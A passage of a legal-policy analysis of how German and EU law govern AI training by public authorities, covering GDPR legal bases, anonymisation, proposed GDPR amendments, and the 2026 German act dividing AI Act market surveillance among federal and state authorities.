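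This works best for companies. It offers little to the heating grant office, because authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests and the paper concentrates on using AI, not training it. The argument about automated decisions is also incomplete. The paper argues that the AI Act supplies the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, such as human oversight and logging. But Article 22(2)(b) also requires a law that permits the decision, and safeguards alone do not meet that requirement.

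The Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer welcomed the approach because it is quick and can keep up with new technology. It also noted that the paper is not binding, and asked legislators to endorse its principles, if only in recitals. For systems that are not high-risk, it still saw a need for legislation where Article 10(5) does not apply. Roßnagel's argument is stronger, at least for public authorities. Hamburg's parliament seems to have taken the same view, since it had passed a statutory permission a year earlier.

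### Anonymous data

An authority could avoid many of these problems if its training data were anonymous. Roßnagel therefore counts AI development among the main beneficiaries of the European Court of Justice's judgment on the files sent to Deloitte (C-413/23 P). The court rejected the view that coded data are always personal if somebody holds the key. But on his reading, a controller's means of identifying people include help from others.

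The heating grant office could replace all names with codes and send the files to a software company to train the model. If the company has no key and no other way to identify the applicants, the files are anonymous for the company, and it can train on them without the GDPR applying. The office still has the key, so the files remain personal data for the office, and it needs a legal basis to pass them on. It must also name possible recipients to applicants when it collects their data, even if the recipients cannot identify anyone. If the office trains the model itself, the judgment hardly helps, because the office can look up every applicant in its own records.

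Removing names may not be enough to prevent identification. A file about a baker with five children in a small village can identify him even without his name. The judgment makes it easier to share well-prepared data with an outside developer, but it does not replace the permission that Roßnagel says is missing.

### Technology neutrality and manufacturers

Roßnagel sees a general fault in the GDPR behind these individual problems. It is technology-neutral, so the same rules apply to an address list, a video conference and a language model. By his count, only 50 articles contain substantive requirements for all of these, in every part of society. He thinks such abstract rules leave people unsure what is allowed. Some then do nothing, while others do far more than the law requires, to be safe.

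Boris Paal (2026), a law professor, similarly criticised the GDPR's "one-size-fits-all" approach in slides for the Munich chamber of commerce. But he also thinks the regulation neglects its aim of promoting the free movement of data, which is not Roßnagel's main concern.

The Deutscher Anwaltverein defends technology-neutral rules. It asks whether every new technology will need its own rule on legitimate interests if AI gets one. Special rules can also divide up what users experience as a single system. For example, the database in a RAG system is not part of the AI system in the narrow sense, so a permission for AI systems might not cover it. This is a serious objection to badly drafted special rules, but it is less persuasive against permissions for public authorities, which need a law anyway.

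Roßnagel also sees a way to make the rules more specific without changing the GDPR. Under Article 40, industry associations can draw up codes of conduct for their field, which a data protection authority approves. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted the credit agencies' code as guidance on how long they may store data. A code can clarify duties, but it cannot give an authority a missing legal basis.

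Roßnagel also proposes shifting duties to manufacturers. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, but most controllers buy their systems ready-made. He argues that duties should fall on those who cause a risk, have the power to prevent it and can do so most cheaply. A manufacturer knows how its product processes data. It could change the design once and supply template documentation that would spare millions of users the work.

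In 2022 the Data Protection Conference found that, under Microsoft's contract terms, customers could not prove that they were using Microsoft 365 lawfully. Roßnagel negotiated with the company from July 2024 to November 2025. Microsoft revised its terms for public bodies and provided more documentation, and he concluded that Hessian users could comply if they followed his recommendations. He did not technically examine the individual services. One manufacturer's changes helped users across the state, but they required 16 months of talks and Microsoft's agreement. A statutory duty would depend less on a company's willingness to negotiate.

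### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. It would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. Developers would have to adopt safeguards, such as minimising data when they select sources, and give people an unconditional right to object.

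A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover special categories of data in AI development and operation. Under the accompanying Article 9(5), developers must first try to avoid collecting such data and must remove any they still find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they must at least keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

The reform would solve at most half of the heating grant office's problem. The new exception in Article 9 is not limited to companies, so it might cover medical letters that the office overlooked when it cleared its files. But Article 88c relies on legitimate interests, so the office would still have no ordinary legal basis for the training. Roßnagel makes this point about Article 88c and concludes that the reform would not make a Hessian law unnecessary.

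The exception also works poorly for systems whose purpose involves sensitive data. The Deutscher Anwaltverein gives the example of software that helps children learn to read by tracking their eye movements, which may reveal dyslexia. A developer of such software cannot reasonably promise to avoid sensitive data. The association supports the exception in principle but considers Article 88c unnecessary, because the article largely restates existing law and a recital would be enough.

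The Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz) takes a position closer to Roßnagel's. It had already called for clearer legal bases in its key points of March 2025. In *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of 12 December, it welcomed the Commission's aim of creating more legal certainty for AI. But according to the accompanying press release, it wants specific legal bases for developing, training and operating AI, which goes beyond the Commission's proposals. It also wants to oblige processors, such as cloud companies, to design their services in line with data protection law.

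The proposals were still under discussion in March 2026. In a resolution of 10 March, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026) described the changes to the GDPR as only selective improvements and called for further steps.

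## Which German authorities should supervise AI

The AI Act lets each member state decide who checks compliance. Roßnagel wants Germany's data protection authorities, including his own in Hesse, to supervise at least the AI systems that most endanger fundamental rights. The federal government preferred the Federal Network Agency, which has traditionally regulated energy, telecommunications, post and railways.

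### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 act

In a position paper of 3 May 2024, two weeks before Roßnagel took the chair, the Data Protection Conference initially proposed its members, the data protection authorities, as the general market surveillance authorities for AI, with exceptions such as finance and critical infrastructure. Its main reason, according to a press release (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024), was that these authorities already supervise every AI system that processes personal data, so only they could offer advice and supervision from a single source.

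The federal digital ministry's draft law of September 2025 instead put the Federal Network Agency in charge, even of AI used by the states' own authorities. It provided for an independent chamber within the agency to oversee the most sensitive uses, such as policing. The state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) protested on 4 September in a joint press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). They asked for less than the conference had in 2024. Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, said that neither side needed to handle all market surveillance, but that the data protection authorities should cover the areas most sensitive for fundamental rights.

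The fullest legal argument is in the Datenschutzkonferenz's opinion of 10 October 2025, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. Roßnagel made much the same case in his own name before the Hessian parliament four weeks later and in his activity report for 2025.

The federal government sent its bill to the Bundesrat, which represents the states, on 13 February 2026 and to the Bundestag on 9 March. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) kept the agency and its chamber but made one large concession by letting each state decide who supervises AI in its own public bodies. In his report, whose preface is dated 28 February, Roßnagel still criticises a draft that gives the sensitive systems "completely" to the agency, so he is evidently describing the 2025 version.

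The final act divides responsibilities almost exactly as the bill did. The Federal President signed it on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 29 July, nearly a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

### What the act provides

The act's main part, the KI-MIG, is in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Apart from some special rules, for instance on media companies, it divides market surveillance as follows:

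| AI systems | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Systems that the act does not assign to anyone else | Federal Network Agency |
| Systems connected with products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Systems directly connected with regulated financial services | Usually BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes | Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency (UKIM) |
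| Systems that a state's public bodies put on the market, put into service or use | The authority responsible under state law |

The rule on state bodies overrides the chamber's remit, so the chamber supervises the Federal Police's use of high-risk AI but not that of the police in Frankfurt. The act leaves the choice of authority for the Frankfurt police to Hessian law rather than assigning the role to Roßnagel. The Greens' rejected bill would have given it to his office.

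The chamber consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents, who decide by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Agency staff answer only to them while working for the chamber. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year.

The federal act itself gives the data protection authorities no market surveillance role. Market surveillance authorities must involve them when a matter affects the data protection authorities' remit, and each side must tell the other about planned measures that concern the other. When the Federal Network Agency runs a regulatory sandbox, the responsible data protection authority assesses whether the project meets the data protection conditions in Article 59 of the AI Act. Otherwise, the data protection authorities keep their existing tasks under data protection law.

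The federal government must evaluate the whole arrangement within 18 months (by the end of January 2028) and again within three years. It must involve the data protection authorities both times.

### Article 74(8) of the AI Act

Article 74(8) covers the sensitive areas that the German act gives to the chamber. In the HBDI's report for 2025, Roßnagel writes that the article and recital 159 assign market surveillance in these areas to the authorities responsible under the Law Enforcement Directive, which in Germany are the data protection authorities. He argues that the EU legislator wanted to use these authorities' powers and experience and avoid dual supervision.

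He leaves out half of the provision. Member states can designate either the data protection authorities or "any other authority" that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the directive, which mainly protect the authority's independence. So Germany did not have to choose the data protection authorities, provided its alternative meets those conditions.

The Datenschutzkonferenz reads this alternative narrowly. In its view, the alternative is meant for countries where a separate, fully independent body already supervises data protection under the directive. It relies on recital 159, which mentions powers the directive has conferred on the market surveillance authorities, and infers that these authorities must already have had the powers.

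This reading is hard to reconcile with the article, whose first option already includes every data protection authority under the directive. If the second option covered only such bodies, it would add nothing. The conference also begins its own opinion by criticising the draft for not using the "possibility" in Article 74(8), although an obligation would not normally be called a possibility. Kamp had gone further in September, saying that EU law left German legislators no choice.

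The chamber may not meet all of the directive's conditions. The German act adopts the central requirements of complete independence, no outside influence and no instructions. But the directive also calls for members with the necessary expertise, particularly in data protection, and for an authority with its own staff and a separate public budget. The chamber uses the agency's staff and resources, and the section that creates it does not require its members to have expertise in data protection. Its three members also head the agency, which the digital ministry partly supervises, so they must follow the ministry's instructions in some matters but disregard them when they act as the chamber.

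The German government considered making the whole agency or one of its departments independent. After weighing the legal requirements against practicality, it chose a chamber modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers. Article 74(8) does not provide for such a trade-off.

Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, shares the doubts. At a Science Media Center press briefing in early 2026, he said the chamber in the ministry's draft might violate EU law and warned of infringement proceedings. He added that many other member states had given these areas to their data protection authorities. Like Roßnagel, he said the Act requires this, which overlooks the alternative. A court could still reach the same result, however, because the chamber is only weakly separated from the agency.

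Article 74(8) also requires Hesse to name either its data protection authority or another equally independent body to supervise high-risk systems used by its police. An ordinary department of the interior ministry would not qualify. Roßnagel's office already qualifies, so Hesse would need a good reason to create a second independent authority.

### Federal supervision of state police and schools

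Roßnagel told the Hessischer Landtag that the part of the ministry's draft that let the Federal Network Agency supervise Hessian authorities was unconstitutional. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, leaves public tasks to the states unless it provides otherwise, and the states normally also carry out federal laws. He named schools, universities, culture and the police as fields in which only the states legislate and administer. He said that federal supervision of AI in these fields would violate basic principles of federalism.

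The Datenschutzkonferenz made a more detailed argument from Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which allows the federation to give tasks to a federal authority only in matters on which the federation can legislate. The ministry relied on the federal power over economic law. The conference accepted that this power covers a state body that develops AI for a market. But a school authority that builds software for its own schools, or a police force that uses a system to search for suspects, does not take part in a market. The conference concluded that these cases fall under school law or police law, which belong to the states.

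One can reply that the agency would examine only the software. Checking whether a grading system is accurate and well documented does not involve deciding what pupils should learn. If the federation can set up supervision of a product, it is not obvious why it should lose that power when the buyer is a school.

This is a reasonable answer for technical requirements, but less reasonable for the duties of those who use AI. To judge whether police may search a crowd with facial recognition, the agency would have to interpret the Hessian police act as well as Article 5 of the AI Act. Calling the AI Act product law does not much strengthen the case for the agency either, because, as the conference points out, the states are normally responsible for market surveillance under German product safety law.

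Hacker agreed that it was unclear how the agency could constitutionally supervise high-risk AI in schools and universities. He would still have preferred uniform supervision, secured by agreements with the states.

The German implementing act avoids the problem by leaving the supervision of state bodies to authorities under state law. Roßnagel had asked for this, although no court has had to decide whether his constitutional argument was right. The federal government still defends its power to regulate the rest on the ground that it is economic law, and his objection does not apply to private companies.

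### Two authorities for one system

Roßnagel's argument about bureaucracy starts from the fact that data protection law continues to apply alongside the AI Act, so data protection authorities remain responsible whenever an AI system processes personal data. If the Federal Network Agency supervises the same system under the AI Act, two authorities deal with one case. The agency cannot take over data protection, because EU law reserves that for independent data protection authorities. Roßnagel concludes that a single authority can handle such cases only if the data protection authorities also supervise AI under the Act.

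The facial recognition system in Frankfurt's Bahnhofsviertel is an example of how this could work. The AI Act requires such a system to log its use, including the images that led to a match. Police must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. A market surveillance authority needs the logs to find out why the software picked out the wrong person. Roßnagel has to ask who can open them and when the police must delete them, since they contain images of people who may have done nothing wrong. Under the ministry's draft, the police would have had to satisfy both the chamber in Bonn and Roßnagel in Wiesbaden about the same logs.

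Neither could have reviewed an individual search. That is up to the courts, and the German act expressly excludes such reviews from the chamber's tasks.

Hesse can now avoid most of this duplication by naming Roßnagel's office as the market surveillance authority for its public bodies. If it names another authority, dual supervision will continue within the state. Some duplication might remain even with his office in charge. When the police buy software from a company, the rule on state bodies covers the police, but its wording seems to leave the company's duties as provider to the chamber. If the software misidentified women more often than men, the Hessian authority could deal with its use in Frankfurt, but the chamber would have to deal with the defect itself.

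If one authority were in charge, its power over the police would still be limited. Before taking measures under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority must let the body that oversees the police comment. It can skip this step in urgent cases for most public bodies, but not for law enforcement authorities. No authority can fine a public body for breaching the AI Act.

The German federal government expected cooperation between authorities to cost about €6.9 million a year, of which the states would bear €5.2 million. This estimate covers more than dual supervision, including expert reports on cybersecurity, for example. Data protection authorities would also have to work with other regulators if they supervised AI.

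The federal government's main objection was that Roßnagel's solution would move the duplication elsewhere. A company selling recruitment software throughout Germany might have to deal with several AI Act authorities instead of one, each with its own interpretation of the law. The government also feared disputes over which authority was responsible, and competition between authorities for scarce AI specialists. Hacker praised the planned single contact point for companies but warned that dividing the work among a federal commissioner and 17 state data protection authorities (Bavaria has two) would cause considerable fragmentation.

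At the hearing, Richter answered that state authorities are close to citizens and companies, have built up expertise over decades, and would together have more staff than a central office, though still far too few. Nina Eisenhardt of the Greens noted that the association of Hessian counties saw an advantage in keeping the same contact in Hesse.

Both sides can therefore claim to offer a single contact point, but for different people. A software company with customers in every state benefits from one interpretation of the AI Act, even if it still has to deal with a data protection authority. A county office in Hesse never deals with the other 15 states and already asks Roßnagel about data protection, so it would be simpler to ask him about the AI Act too. His argument about dual supervision is strong for public bodies and much weaker for companies. The German act broadly follows this distinction,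 but does not require the states to choose their data protection authorities.

Roßnagel also opposes federal plans to centralise data protection supervision of companies, because small firms mostly prefer an authority nearby and the Federal Commissioner would need about 900 posts instead of 430. He would prefer that one authority decide for the others in cases that cross state borders, and that majority decisions of the Data Protection Conference be binding.

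A new coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency is supposed to encourage consistent interpretation of the AI Act. It can advise the states' authorities and bring them together in a committee, but the German act gives it no power to overrule them.

### Product safety or fundamental rights

Roßnagel also told the Hessischer Landtag that market surveillance serves to detect and remove harm to fundamental rights, and that an authority already doing this work is "the very best" one for the task. This argument depends on equating high risk with danger to fundamental rights, which fits Annex III better than Annex I.

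The German federal government sees the AI Act as product regulation. In its view, the Act protects fundamental rights, but its main aim is to create uniform market rules and legal certainty so that companies can innovate. The government argued that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation.

There are good reasons for this. A market surveillance authority has to assess technical documentation, accuracy and resistance to attack, and may have to take a product off the market. In arguing that the states should enforce the AI Act, the Datenschutzkonferenz itself says that the Act has the character of product safety law. Data protection is also only one fundamental right among several. If software rejects an applicant because of her age, she has suffered discrimination even if the employer handled her data flawlessly. By Roßnagel's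 reasoning, an anti-discrimination body would also have a claim to supervise that system.

But product law can protect fundamental rights too. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of law in Vienna who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, defended the decision to treat AI like an ordinary product, though she noted that, unlike other products, it largely creates risks to fundamental rights. The choice of authority depends on which expertise it is more likely to lack in a given case. An authority is more likely to lack knowledge of the machine when it supervises the software in a machine tool, and knowledge of what police may do with information about people when it supervises software that helps them choose whom to investigate. Data protection authorities have been checking how police use such information for decades.

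Hacker similarly distinguished supervising police or prosecutors from supervising companies, because police and prosecutors mostly use AI and rarely develop it for a market. He said innovation matters less there and wanted stronger supervision of fundamental rights. This supports Roßnagel in the areas covered by Article 74(8), but not the conference's much broader claim of 2024. Roßnagel's own request in Hesse was also narrower than that claim. He asked parliament to limit the market surveillance in the Greens' bill to high-risk systems, although this would have reduced his powers.

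### Supervision and innovation under one roof

The Greens' bill would have created a central contact point for AI, bound by Roßnagel's instructions, to handle supervision and promote innovation. At the hearing, Peter Parycek of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute for communication systems, said that these aims conflicted and that a single organisation could hardly reconcile them, since a data protection authority concentrates on control and upholding the law. He proposed an independent organisation for innovation.

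Roßnagel took this as an argument against giving market surveillance to his office and replied that there is no innovation without protecting fundamental rights. Parycek then clarified that he had "of course" meant supervision to stay with the data protection commissioner, and that only tasks such as running a sandbox or working with researchers belonged elsewhere. He said that he and Roßnagel agreed.

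Parycek's concern applies at least as much to the solution Germany adopted. The Federal Network Agency has to supervise AI, advise companies on the AI Act, run at least one sandbox and promote networks in the AI industry. Its president also chairs the chamber that supervises AI in policing. The chamber's independence offers some protection against this conflict, but ordinary market surveillance has no such separation.

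The data protection authorities have not entirely avoided the problem either. In its opinion of October 2025, the Datenschutzkonferenz asked for these authorities to have a clear right to run their own AI sandboxes focused on data protection. It pointed out that developers who follow an authority's guidance there in good faith are protected from fines. This protection makes a sandbox attractive, but by giving guidance the authority helps to shape a product it may later have to object to. If Hesse puts Roßnagel in charge of market surveillance and he opens a sandbox, he will need to separate the staff who advise developers from those who investigate them.
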